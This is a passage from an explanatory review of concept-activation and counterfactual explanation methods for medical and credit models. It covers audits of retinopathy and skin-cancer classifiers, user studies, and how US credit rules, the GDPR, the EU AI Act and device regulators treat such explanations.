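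*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion with a different measure. A second model tries to predict how the first will answer a set of related questions, once with the first model's explanation and once without it. The difference in accuracy is the simulatability gain:

$$\text{gain} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{with explanation}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{without explanation}}$$

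The paper concludes that models' explanations of themselves help to predict their behaviour. This is compatible with the failures Mayne and colleagues found. An explanation that a bigger house would be worth more can improve predictions about many other houses, even if the model can't give the size at which its answer for this house would change. A refused applicant, however, needs the exact figure that would change the decision.

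*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tests ten open-weight models on ordinary text, where they judge the sentiment of a passage or whether one sentence follows from another. It checks whether each counterfactual reverses the model's prediction, and compares the words the model changed with those that human annotators had marked as the reason for the label. A counterfactual can pass the first test and fail the second. For example, a model might reverse its verdict on a film review by changing the director's name, which would be a valid counterfactual but also a sign that the model judges reviews on the wrong grounds.

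A lender that uses a language model can search for a counterfactual by querying the model, as it would with any other system, instead of relying on the model's own explanation. It can then confirm the result in a new conversation. For a form with four features, it could even try every combination, as Mayne and colleagues did.

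## What have the tools found in medical and lending models?

Researchers have applied concept scores mainly to medical images, and counterfactuals to both medical images and loan decisions. Some checked their findings by asking a specialist or running a separate experiment, while others relied on published guidelines.

### Grading diabetic retinopathy

Kim and colleagues computed relative TCAV scores for a network that grades retinal photographs and discussed the results with a medical expert. For grade 4, the scores were high for the signs they considered relevant and low for one they considered irrelevant. *A Survey of Explainable AI and Proposal for a Discipline of Explanation* (2023) lists the relevant signs as laser scars, bleeding in front of the retina or into the gel that fills the eye, and new blood vessels with fibrous tissue. The irrelevant sign was venous beading, an uneven swelling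 of the veins.

The agreement is less impressive when compared with the grading criteria that Storås and Sundgaard (2023) summarise in slides for their talk *Looking into Concept Explanation Methods for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification*. Venous beading is a sign of grade 3, so its low score suggests that the network separates the two most severe grades, but isn't evidence that it ignores medically meaningless features. New vessels and bleeding define grade 4, but laser scars aren't among the criteria because they come from earlier treatment. A network that relied on the scars might do well on already treated patients and worse on the undiagnosed patients screening is meant to find.

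For grade 1, the scores did not match medical practice. They were high for microaneurysms, as expected, but also for HMA, a type of aneurysm finding that is more common at grade 2. The network often graded mild cases as moderate, and the doctor said she would like to tell it to give HMA less weight at grade 1.

The error pattern supports the doctor's suspicion but doesn't prove that HMA causes the errors. A TCAV score is computed from only one class's logit, but HMA would explain the errors only if it raised the grade-2 logit more than the grade-1 logit. An analyst could test this by measuring how sensitive the difference between the two logits is to HMA, or by reducing the network's use of HMA and counting the errors again. Kim and colleagues report neither test.

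For their full paper, which has the same title as their talk, Storås and Sundgaard (2024) trained a new network on photographs from four public collections, about 42,000 in all. It graded 81.2% of test photographs correctly. About 68% of the photographs in the collections show no disease, so a network could score well by rarely predicting disease. Accuracy averaged over the five grades was lower, at 62.3%.

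They tested six concepts in the last block of layers before the output. For each concept they used 45 photographs that showed it and 20 different sets of 45 that didn't, and they balanced the other findings between the two sides to reduce entanglement. They then computed scores for 50 photographs of each grade:

| Grade | Signs in the criteria | Concepts with high TCAV scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | microaneurysms only | microaneurysms |
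| 2 | more than microaneurysms, but less severe than grade 3 | abnormal small vessels, soft exudates, microaneurysms |
| 3 | widespread bleeding, venous beading or prominent abnormal small vessels | all except new vessels |
| 4 | new vessels, or bleeding into the gel or in front of the retina | new vessels, then hard exudates and bleeding |

Exudates are deposits or pale patches on the retina. Unexpectedly, the abnormal small vessels typical of grade 3 ranked highest for grade 2. Storås and Sundgaard checked the data and found that several grade-2 photographs did contain such vessels. The network had also graded several grade-3 photographs as grade 2. They concluded that the high score was reasonable.

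That may be right, but they looked for the explanation after seeing the result. If agreement with the criteria counts in the network's favour and disagreement leads to a search for a harmless explanation, hardly any result could count against the network. A better test would repeat the analysis on grade-2 photographs without the abnormal vessels, where correctly recognising such vessels couldn't produce a high score.

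The result for new vessels at grade 4 has a different weakness. New vessels occur only at grade 4, so a CAV that separates photographs with and without them may largely represent grade 4 itself. The heart-rhythm study had the same problem with uneven heartbeats and fibrillation. An analyst could avoid the problem here by drawing the contrast set from grade-4 eyes that have bleeding but no new vessels. However, examples would be scarce, because only 49 photographs in the collections were labeled for new vessels.

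No ophthalmologist reviewed these results. Storås and Sundgaard compared them with the guidelines and named specialist feedback as the next step.

They also built a concept bottleneck model, a network that first predicts named concepts and then grades the eye from those predictions alone. The concepts are part of the model, so it isn't a post-hoc explanation. Only 1,842 photographs had both a grade and labels for all six concepts. The model trained on that collection graded 24.8% of the combined test set correctly. Within the same collection, it graded 55.0% correctly, compared with 66.7% for the ordinary network.

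The bottleneck lets a doctor correct a concept and see the grade change. When Storås and Sundgaard corrected wrong concepts throughout the test set, accuracy averaged over grades rose from 56.0% to 59.0%, but overall accuracy fell by one percentage point. Correcting concepts only in the photographs the model had misgraded raised the average to 69.4%. A clinic couldn't count on that gain, because it wouldn't know in advance which grades were wrong.

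### An audit of five skin-cancer classifiers

DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) used counterfactual images in the most thorough of these audits, *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*. They examined five systems that distinguish melanoma from harmless lookalikes. Two were smartphone apps, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection. DeepDerm reproduced a well-known academic classifier, and another system imitated the winner of a 2020 competition. The fifth, ModelDerm 2018, was an earlier version of a product approved for use in Europe. Its developers declined to release the later version, so the audit doesn't directly cover the product patients use.

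For each system, the researchers trained one generative model on dermoscopic images (magnified pictures of the skin) and another on ordinary photographs. From each starting image, the model produced one version that was classified as benign and one that was classified as malignant. Comparing two generated images guards against mistaking changes the model makes to every image for changes that affect the classification.

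Two dermatologists rejected images with visible flaws. The researchers kept only starting images that worked for all five systems, which left 100 dermoscopic images and 92 photographs, or 960 pairs across the five systems. The dermatologists judged the pairs independently, without knowing which system a pair came from or which version the system classified as malignant. They chose the image that looked more like melanoma and listed every difference they noticed. At first they described the differences in their own words, and the researchers later turned these descriptions into a menu that still allowed new entries.

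| Feature | Effect on the classifiers | Medical status |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | more malignant, except for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images | recognised sign |
| More colours in the lesion | usually more malignant | recognised sign |
| Blue-white veil over the lesion | more malignant, chiefly for the competition model | recognised sign |
| Hair on the surrounding skin | usually more benign in dermoscopic images, sometimes more malignant in photographs | no established role |
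| Pinker surroundings | more benign or more malignant, depending on the system | probably lighting or colour balance |
| Darker surrounding skin in photographs | more malignant | no established role |

Darker lesions were the most common difference for every system. ModelDerm's developers had never trained it on dermoscopic images, which makes its reversal easier to understand. Darker surrounding skin had its most prominent effect in the competition model, whose training images showed only light skin. DeGrave and colleagues couldn't tell whether the generated images represented darker skin or poorer lighting, but either could lead to worse results for patients with dark skin.

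The researchers confirmed one finding without generated images. They shifted the colours of all 20,260 dermoscopic images by a set amount and ran the classifiers again. Pinker images lowered DeepDerm's melanoma score and raised Scanoma's, as the counterfactuals had indicated. The largest average change was a drop of 0.17 in DeepDerm's score, on a scale from 0 to 1. This is strong evidence of a fault, because anyone with the classifier and the images can repeat the test without relying on a generative model or a dermatologist's judgement. No comparable method could add or remove hair or a pigment pattern without changing anything else, so the other findings depend on the counterfactuals.

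They also tested whether a generative model might change features that the classifier does not use. They trained a classifier on images without red dots, then trained generators on data in which every melanoma had a red dot in the corner. Their original method altered the dot, which would have misled an auditor into thinking that the classifier used it. Their revised method did not change the dot. This is reassuring, although a dot in a corner is easier to separate from the lesion than redness or hair.

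The counts don't measure how much each feature matters. Dermatologists will record an obvious change more often than a subtle one, even if the subtle change has a larger effect on the score. The researchers also reduced the weight of the penalty for altering the original image, from 100 to 3, until the differences became visible. That made the images useful to dermatologists but left the audit unable to detect reliance on patterns too faint to see.

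Later work has improved the images more than the evidence that they are useful. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* (2025) used diffusion models to generate retinal counterfactuals that eye specialists could hardly distinguish from real images. A realistic image can still misrepresent what the classifier uses. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) proposes a method that relies only on the classifier, so there is no separate generative model to mislead the auditor. The paper leaves to future work whether clinicians find the images useful for auditing.

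### Explaining credit decisions

*Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) uses loan data from Lending Club, a platform on which individuals lent to one another. It compares counterfactuals for accepted and refused loans with importance weights, a form of feature attribution, and lists all the counterfactual explanations for one refused loan. The paper concludes that the weights don't fully explain decisions because they don't show which features would have to change to reverse the outcome.

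Suppose a loan applicant needs a score of at least zero, and her income contributes −1.0, her debts −0.8, her payment history −0.6 and everything else +0.9, for a total of −1.5. Bringing income's contribution to zero would still leave her at −0.5. She would also need to do the same for either her debts, which would bring her to 0.3, or her payment history, which would bring her to 0.1. Doing this for debts and payment history but not income would leave her at −0.1. A list of weights would rank income first, while the counterfactuals would show that improving her income is necessary but not sufficient.

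The comparison covers what each kind of explanation contains, and isn't evidence that borrowers do better with one than the other. An applicant may also read more into a counterfactual than the model supports. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes a refused applicant who is told that her account balance should be $10,000 higher. She will naturally assume that a larger balance would also be enough, but for a complex model this can be false. The paper proposes that explanations come with cards connecting them to real-world interpretations like hers. A lender can check this assumption by running the model at a range of higher balances before sending the letter.

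### Do explanations improve people's decisions?

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, asked 288 online participants to act as loan officers. Each participant practised on eight applications from a public dataset and then decided another eight, with a bonus for correct answers. One group worked without help. Another saw a model's prediction, its confidence and its overall accuracy. The other four groups saw this information plus one type of explanation: three similar applications, SHAP values, an if-then rule or three counterfactuals from DiCE.

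The model was right in about 83% of test cases, but Cau and Spano picked the eight applications so that it was wrong on three. Someone who always followed it would have scored 62.5%. They report that counterfactuals improved participants' overall accuracy, even though participants found them harder to understand. When the model was right, participants who saw counterfactuals relied on it more and found the task easier. Feature-based explanations, which the researchers had expected to work best, brought no such improvement.

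This result is encouraging but preliminary, because the benefit for counterfactuals wasn't one of Cau and Spano's hypotheses and each group had only about 48 people. Participants' greater reliance on correct predictions also doesn't show that they got better at catching wrong ones, which is what a bank wants from a human reviewer. They were judging other people's applications, so the experiment can't show whether counterfactuals help a refused applicant decide what to do next.

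*Improving Model Understanding and Trust with Counterfactual Explanations of Model Confidence* (2022) tested how well people could predict a model's behaviour, using data about income and human resources. Participants saw three cases and picked the one on which they thought the model would be most confident. One group saw no counterfactuals, another saw them in a table, and a third saw them in a graph. This kind of test measures understanding more directly than asking people whether they understand. However, someone who can pick the right case may still not know where the model's decision boundary lies.

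Counterfactuals can also create false beliefs in people who are deciding how to act. *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions* (2022) reports experiments on factors that affect salary. Seeing counterfactuals for an AI system's predictions changed people's beliefs about what causes higher pay in the real world. When a note of warning was added, people's causal beliefs were no different from those of people who hadn't seen counterfactuals. A lender could easily add such a note, but the experiments measured beliefs, so they can't establish whether applicants would make better choices.

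Satisfaction is a poor substitute for these measures. Domnich and her co-workers collected ratings of counterfactuals from over 200 people and modelled their satisfaction from qualities such as feasibility, completeness and trust. The ratings can help designers produce explanations that people like, but in Cau and Spano's study, the explanations that participants found less understandable improved their accuracy.

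Concept explanations have a mixed record with users too. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) studied people who worked with concept bottleneck models and could correct the concepts. In one study, experts distinguished melanoma from a common harmless growth. In a larger one, lay participants tried to find the best move in blackjack. Accuracy on the concepts rose, but accuracy on the task mostly fell, so correcting a model's intermediate concepts does not necessarily improve the final decision. The expert group was small and lacked the patient histories and high-quality images that a clinic might provide. The models also had their concepts built in, so the result may not carry over to CAVs.

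### Looking for a fault nobody has named

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted faults in models to test whether explanations would reveal them. Their co-author Been Kim had led the original TCAV work. In one experiment, they added a hospital's tag to the hand X-rays of all pre-puberty children in the training data, so a network trained to estimate bone age could use the tag as a shortcut.

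To confirm that a network had learned the shortcut, the researchers added the tag to X-rays that the network had not classified as pre-puberty and measured the share that it then classified as pre-puberty. This measure is similar to the probability of sufficiency that Bjøru and colleagues use for concepts. The researchers counted a network as faulty if the share was above 85%, and as normal if it was below 10% for every planted signal and class. Because they had measured the fault directly, they could judge each explanation method against a known answer.

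When the analyst knew what to look for, TCAV and heatmaps could detect visible signals such as a tag or stripes, but they were less effective at detecting a blurred background. Heatmaps also falsely indicated that normal networks relied on a planted signal. When the analyst didn't know the signal and had only ordinary images, none of the methods could conclusively distinguish faulty networks from normal ones.

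The researchers then ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use after seeing its predictions alone or with a heatmap, TCAV scores or the training images that had most influenced the model. A random half were told that the model might rely on spurious signals. Only TCAV helped expose this fault, and only when participants had been told about the possibility and the signal was visible.

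A hospital that doesn't think to test for a tag will get no TCAV score for one. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some post-hoc explanations may detect unknown spurious signals, and it proposes a measure for comparing all types of explanation on this task. Even if explanations for faulty and normal models differ measurably, a user who sees only one model still has to recognise that something is wrong.

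The dermatology audit partly avoided this problem by letting the dermatologists describe whatever they saw. They could still miss a feature that rarely appeared, and DeGrave and colleagues give the example of patches in the images they examined. If a feature occurs in 1% of images, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none. Clean results for five systems on the same 100 images wouldn't help, because a feature missing from those images would be missing from all five tests.

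To estimate how much evidence an audit provides when it finds no faults, a validator can plant a fault in a copy of the model, as Adebayo and colleagues did. The validator trains the copy on data that contains a shortcut, confirms that the copy uses it, and gives the copy to auditors who don't know about it. If they miss the shortcut, their failure to find faults in the real model is weak evidence that it has none. Even if they find an obvious shortcut, such as a hospital tag, the validator still has to repeat the test with less obvious ones, such as a blurred background.

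## What must an explanation establish under current rules?

The required content of an explanation depends on who receives it and why. A lender can audit its model thoroughly and still break the law by giving a refused applicant the wrong reasons. The US rule on credit refusals, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the EU's AI Act don't name concept activation vectors or counterfactual explanations, so a firm that relies on either tool has to argue that its use of the tool meets more general requirements.

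### Reasons for a credit refusal in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination in lending and requires lenders to give reasons when they turn someone down. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, the statement of reasons "must be specific and indicate the principal reason(s) for the ...". A lender can't just tell the applicant that her score was too low.

*Comment for 1002.9*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) official comments on how lenders should apply the rule, requires reasons that "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender can't leave out a factor that was a principal reason, even one that will puzzle the applicant, such as the age of her car. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why the factor counted against her. For example, it can list "length of residence" without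 adding that the residence was too short. The comments set no fixed number of reasons, but the CFPB thinks giving more than four is unlikely to help.

A counterfactual gives the applicant a figure to aim for, which these comments don't require. But the feature it changes may not be the principal reason. The comments describe two acceptable ways for a lender with a scoring system to find the principal reasons. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for applicants who only just passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants.

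Suppose a lender gives points for three factors and approves anyone with at least 150. One applicant gets 140:

| Factor | Her points | Average for applicants who just passed | Difference | Change that would add 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 20 | 50 | −30 | two more years |
| Income | 65 | 55 | +10 | $10,000 more a year |
| Card balance | 55 | 47 | +8 | $2,000 less owed |
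| **Total** | **140** | **152** | **−12** | |

The principal reason is the length of her credit history, the only factor on which she did worse than people who just passed. The nearest counterfactual, however, is to owe $2,000 less, because dividing the three changes by their median absolute deviations of 4 years, $12,000 and $5,000 gives distances of 0.50, 0.83 and 0.40. Her card balance was one of her strengths, so a letter that gave it as the principal reason would be wrong, but the letter could correctly tell her that she would have got the loan with $2,000 less debt.

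The principal reason and the counterfactual differ because the first is based on comparing her with other applicants and the second on comparing her with a changed version of herself. She could use the principal reason to understand what held her score down, and the counterfactual to identify something she may be able to fix in a few months.

Principal reasons aren't unique either. If the averages for all applicants were 45, 70 and 40, her differences would be −25, −5 and +15. Credit history would still come first, but income, which was a strength under the other method, could become a second reason. Anyone checking the notice needs to know which averages the lender used.

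The comments also allow a lender to select its reasons by any other method with "substantially similar" results. In this example, searching for the nearest counterfactual clearly fails that test. The lender could restrict the search to credit history and report that two more years would have been enough, but it would first have to identify credit history as the principal reason in another way. The comments don't stop a lender from adding a counterfactual to a notice that already gives the principal reasons.

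The comments assume that each factor has its own score. A scorecard provides these scores, but a neural network doesn't, so the lender has to estimate them with an attribution method such as SHAP. The CFPB warned in *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) that post-hoc methods only approximate a model and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation. A counterfactual is easier to check, but even a valid one doesn't establish the principal reason for the decision.

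CAVs fit the rule worse. A TCAV score describes a class of applicants, so it can't identify the principal reason for one refusal. A lender could calculate the concept sensitivity for a single applicant, but a concept such as "unstable finances" isn't one of the factors the model scored. The CFPB (2024) considered a similar problem in a circular. If a model refused someone because of her profession, the bureau wrote, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate reason, even if the lender believed the profession mattered because of future earnings.

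Sometimes neither tool should supply the reasons, because the model didn't make the decision. If an applicant passes the scoring stage and a loan officer then refuses her, the reasons must come from the officer's review. If the lender automatically refuses anyone who has declared bankruptcy, it must give the bankruptcy as the reason.

### What the withdrawn circulars change

The CFPB's warnings about post-hoc methods and vague labels come from two circulars. In Circular 2022-03, it concluded that a lender can't use a model too complex for the lender to give specific and accurate reasons, and that failing to understand its own model is no defence. In Circular 2023-03, it told lenders not to tick the nearest reason on a sample form if that reason was inaccurate.

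The CFPB withdrew both on 12 May 2025, along with 65 other documents (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (CFPB, 2025) gives three grounds: the bureau now issues guidance only where this is necessary and reduces the burden on firms, it is cutting back its enforcement, and firms had no strong reason to rely on documents that were generally not binding. The bureau called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" and said that it wouldn't prioritise action against firms that departed from the guidance while it was withdrawn.

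Lenders must still give specific and accurate reasons, because the Act and Regulation B require them. The circulars stated that they imposed no legal requirements on outside parties. A lender that now sends vague reasons may face less risk from the CFPB, but state attorneys general, bank regulators and applicants can also take action. They can no longer cite the circulars as the CFPB's current view, although they can make the same arguments from the wording of the rule.

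Regulation B changed on 21 July 2026. *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, by the law firm Cooley, lists three changes, none of which concerns the statement of reasons. The most important change for model evidence removes the "effects test", under which a neutral practice could be unlawful if it disadvantaged a protected group. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) reports that a lawsuit in the federal court for the District of Columbia seeks to overturn the new rule.

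If the rule survives, an audit showing that a model's reliance on postcode leads to more refusals for one racial group would no longer be enough on its own to support a claim under Regulation B. The counterfactual that Bob withheld would still matter. His model approved Alice when her recorded gender was changed, which suggests that it treated her differently because of her gender.

### The right to an explanation in the European Union

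An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet gave her information suggesting that her credit standing was very good, and told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The dispute led to the Court of Justice of the European Union's ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) on 27 February 2025.

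Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that this gives them "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of the result it produced for them. In 2017, Wachter and colleagues had read the regulation as creating no such binding right.

The operative part of the ruling requires a company to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data, in a concise and intelligible form. An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted Dun & Bradstreet to disclose, among other things, the mathematical formula and the customer's value for each factor. A company must explain its model even if the model is complex, but the Court decided that neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be a sufficient explanation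 by itself, because most people couldn't follow either one.

The Court came close to endorsing counterfactuals, though it didn't use the word. In paragraph 62, it said the Vienna court could find it sufficiently transparent to tell the customer to what extent a change in her data "would have led to a different result". In the scorecard example, a lender could rely on this passage to tell the applicant that she would have got the loan if she had owed $2,000 less, whereas a US lender would have to cite her credit history.

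But a European lender can't safely assume that one counterfactual is always enough. The Court wrote that the national court "could" accept such information in a case like this one, and the passage isn't in the operative part of the ruling. The explanation must also let the person understand which of her data the company used. If the lender describes only a change in card balance, the applicant doesn't learn that her income and credit history also counted. On a cautious reading, the lender should list the data it used and then show how changes in several of them would have affected the result. This is an inference from the judgment, since the Court didn't prescribe a format.

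Because of the words "actually applied", the law requires an explanation to be faithful. If the real profile differed from the one Dun & Bradstreet had shown the customer, the company had to explain the difference. A lender therefore takes a risk if it produces counterfactuals from a simplified copy of its model, because the copy may approve a changed application that the real model would reject.

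The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), summarises the explanation's purpose as enabling the person to understand and challenge the decision. A counterfactual chosen because it is easy to act on may be of little help to someone who wants to challenge a refusal. If the model penalised an applicant for her address, for instance, she would want to know that even if she had no intention of moving.

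A TCAV score might help a company describe the general principles of its model, but the company would still have to explain the individual result.

The right covers decisions that a company makes solely by automated means and that have legal or similarly serious effects. The Court had already decided in the 2023 SCHUFA case that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. A credit agency therefore can't always avoid the duty to explain by pointing out that someone else refused the contract. If it claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

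### What bank supervisors ask for

Supervisors ask whether a bank controls the risks of its models and rarely prescribe a form of explanation. The main US text is the guidance that the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued on 17 April 2026. It replaced guidance from 2011. The OCC also rescinded its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

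Under the new guidance, banks should test their models, check that the design is conceptually sound, compare predictions with outcomes and monitor models in use. The Federal Reserve briefly mentions interpretability measures but leaves the choice of method to the bank. A validator could search for counterfactuals in which changing a suspicious feature reverses a refusal, or use CAVs to test whether a network that reads scanned documents responds to the make of scanner. Either test could contribute to a validation, but the bank would still need to compare the model's predictions with what happened to its borrowers.

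The guidance also covers models from outside vendors. If a vendor gives the bank only query access, the bank will have to rely on counterfactuals.

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative and agentic AI, so it doesn't cover a language model that decides on loans and then explains its own decisions. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". A supervisor therefore couldn't penalise a bank under the guidance just for skipping every explanation test, although a faulty model could still lead the bank to break other rules.

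According to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, the guidance applies to AI models that are neither generative nor agentic. That interpretation follows fairly directly from the exclusion and would cover an ordinary credit-scoring network. American Banker concludes that banks will have to sort out many questions about AI themselves. The agencies plan to ask for public input on how banks use AI, including the kinds the guidance excludes.

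Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, which supervises banks and insurers, published Guideline E-23 on model risk in September 2025, but it does not take effect until 1 May 2027. Its definition of a model includes AI and machine-learning methods, without the US exclusion for generative systems. Like the US agencies, the Canadian supervisor expects institutions to examine riskier models more closely. An institution can use concept activation vectors or counterfactual explanations in that examination, but can't treat the results as automatic proof of compliance.

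The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, published twelve practices for adopting AI on 15 October 2026. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026), a Greek news report, describes the practice on explainability. Institutions should understand how systems differ in explainability. Where appropriate and feasible, they should choose more explainable systems or consider compensating controls, and they should adapt their disclosures to different audiences. A bank could read this as a reason to prefer a small decision tree over a network with post-hoc explanations, but the FSB also allows for the network if other controls are strong enough.

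The FSB also links the amount of human oversight to a system's explainability, risk, complexity and autonomy. A bank that can't explain a model well might therefore have people review more of the model's decisions. This is advice to institutions and supervisors. The law firm Orrick (2026) reports that the FSB did not intend its June draft to create an international standard or a prescriptive approach.

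Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, in a paper for the Bank for International Settlements, discuss using counterfactuals to explain decisions to customers. The paper is meant to inform supervisors and doesn't bind banks. They argue that supervisors may have to allow a less explainable model that performs better, if the bank has suitable safeguards. For models that determine how much capital a bank must hold, they suggest possible limits on where banks may use complex AI. Such limits would protect against some errors that no explanation reveals.

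### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act regulates AI systems partly as products, and places most duties on the provider that develops a system and the deployer that uses it. Annex III of the Act lists systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Many medical devices that use AI are also high-risk, because EU product law already requires an outside body to assess them.

Article 13 requires the provider to make a high-risk system "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The instructions must describe, where applicable, the system's ability to provide information that helps to explain its output. The words "where applicable" make it hard to read the article as a duty to build in a particular explanation tool. A provider might comply by giving clear instructions, known error rates and a description of the cases where the system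 performs badly.

Article 14 requires that the people who oversee the system be able to interpret its output correctly, taking into account, for example, "the interpretation tools and methods available". They must also be able to override the output and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. The quoted phrase is the closest the Act comes to mentioning tools like CAVs and counterfactuals, but it doesn't make any of them compulsory.

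If a provider supplies an explanation, the deployer will need to know its limits. For example, the provider of a retinal system might show doctors a generated image that the system would have given a lower grade. The image generator can also change signs that the network ignores. If the provider didn't warn doctors about this, it would have a weak argument that they could interpret the output correctly.

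Article 86 gives affected people the right to ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision and of "the main elements of the decision taken". It covers decisions that are based on the output of most Annex III systems and have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right.

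For lending, Article 86 should matter mainly when a person makes the final decision with help from a score, because the GDPR right already covers solely automated decisions. Neither tool can supply the whole explanation then. A counterfactual can show what would have changed the score, but only the bank can explain how much the loan officer relied on it. The phrase "main elements" also seems closer to principal reasons than to the smallest change that would have altered the outcome. In the scorecard example, an explanation that mentioned only the card balance would leave out the element that lowered the applicant's score most.

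Most patients will have no claim under Article 86, because it covers only systems listed in Annex III, and a retinal grading system is normally high-risk under the medical device rules instead. The doctor who uses the system benefits from Articles 13 and 14, but the patient has to rely on the doctor, medical law or the GDPR.

The high-risk duties are not yet in effect. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an article in *The National Law Review*, reports that amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. A lender or manufacturer can prepare for Articles 13 and 14, but can't yet claim that an explanation tool has satisfied them.

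The starting date for Article 86 is less clear. The article is outside the chapter on high-risk systems, and under the Act's original timetable it was due to apply from 2 August 2026. But it depends on the classification of high-risk systems, which is in that chapter. A bank could argue that applicants can't use Article 86 until the classification takes effect in December 2027. An applicant could answer that the article has its own starting date. Until a court or an official text settles the point, she has a stronger claim under the GDPR if the decision was fully automated.

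### Medical devices

Device regulators mainly want evidence that a product is safe and works for its intended purpose. In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to design software for "repeatability, reliability and performance in line with their intended use", to manage its risks and to provide clinical evidence. It doesn't require them to explain individual outputs. In June 2025, EU device regulators and the EU's AI Board published MDCG 2025-6, non-binding guidance on how the device rules and the AI Act apply together. It treats the two sets of duties as complementary.

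In one situation, an explanation can determine whether US law treats software as a medical device. Software that supports doctors' decisions isn't legally a device, and so needs no authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), if it meets several conditions. One is that the doctor can "independently review the basis for such recommendations" and doesn't have to rely primarily on them. Another is that the software doesn't analyse medical images, so the manufacturer of a retinal grading system can't avoid regulation by adding an explanation.

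For a tool that recommends treatment from a patient's written records, a counterfactual is probably not enough to meet the condition. Suppose a counterfactual shows a doctor that the tool would have recommended a different drug if the patient's kidney function had been better. She can check the kidney result, but she still doesn't know why the tool recommended one drug over the other or what evidence supports that choice. She would need the medical basis for the recommendation, which may come from guidelines and studies outside the model.

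For software that does count as a device, the FDA recommends transparency but doesn't require concept activation vectors or counterfactual explanations. In June 2024, it published guiding principles on transparency with Health Canada and the UK's medicines regulator. Under these principles, users should receive information about a model's logic "when available", which allows for cases where manufacturers can't provide it. The principles also emphasize information about performance, intended use and known limitations.

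A CAV or a counterfactual can still help a manufacturer find risks that it must control. If a concept test suggests that a network responds to laser scars, the manufacturer should measure the network's accuracy on patients who have never had treatment. A device assessor would learn much more from that measurement than from the TCAV score.

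## Can an outside examiner check the explanation a firm supplies?

A firm that has to explain a decision usually chose the model that made it, and the firm also chooses the explanation method and which result to report. It has little reason to report a result that an applicant could use against it. An outside examiner, such as a bank inspector or a court's expert, therefore has to check whether the explanation is true and find out what the firm left out.

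### When interests conflict

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* distinguishes cooperative settings from adversarial ones. Engineers debugging their own model are in a cooperative setting, because a misleading explanation would hurt all of them. A bank and a refused applicant who suspects discrimination are adversaries, and the bank gains from an explanation nobody can contest. The paper counts medical diagnosis as partly cooperative. That seems right for a doctor using a diagnostic device, but less so for the assessor deciding whether the manufacturer may sell it.

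The argument depends on how much freedom the firm has. The firm can vary the method, its settings, the model and, for some methods, the reference data. On a German credit dataset with 20 features, each person had more than 100 counterfactuals under one ordinary model. In a test on one typical person, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for boosted trees also worked for logistic regression. On breast cancer data, a linear model had many counterfactuals that changed a single variable, while a random forest with similarly low error had none. Each of these choices is reasonable, so an examiner would struggle to object to any of them.

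An examiner also can't reliably judge an explanation by how it looks. SHAP explanations for a classifier with 96% accuracy on the cancer data were hard to tell apart from those for the same classifier trained on random labels.

The paper also argues that checking an explanation makes it redundant. To find out whether the explanation has anything to do with the model, the examiner has to query the model. If she can do that, she can test the model for discrimination directly, with data she chooses, and ignore the firm's explanation.

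This reasoning counts against feature attribution more than against counterfactuals. There is no agreed fact about how much a low income contributed to a refusal, but an examiner can check with one query whether the model would approve the application at an income of £45,000. The query can't show why the firm reported that counterfactual rather than another. TCAV scores are more vulnerable to this reasoning than counterfactuals are. Anyone with access to the model can recompute a score for a given CAV and layer, but several CAVs may represent the concept equally well.

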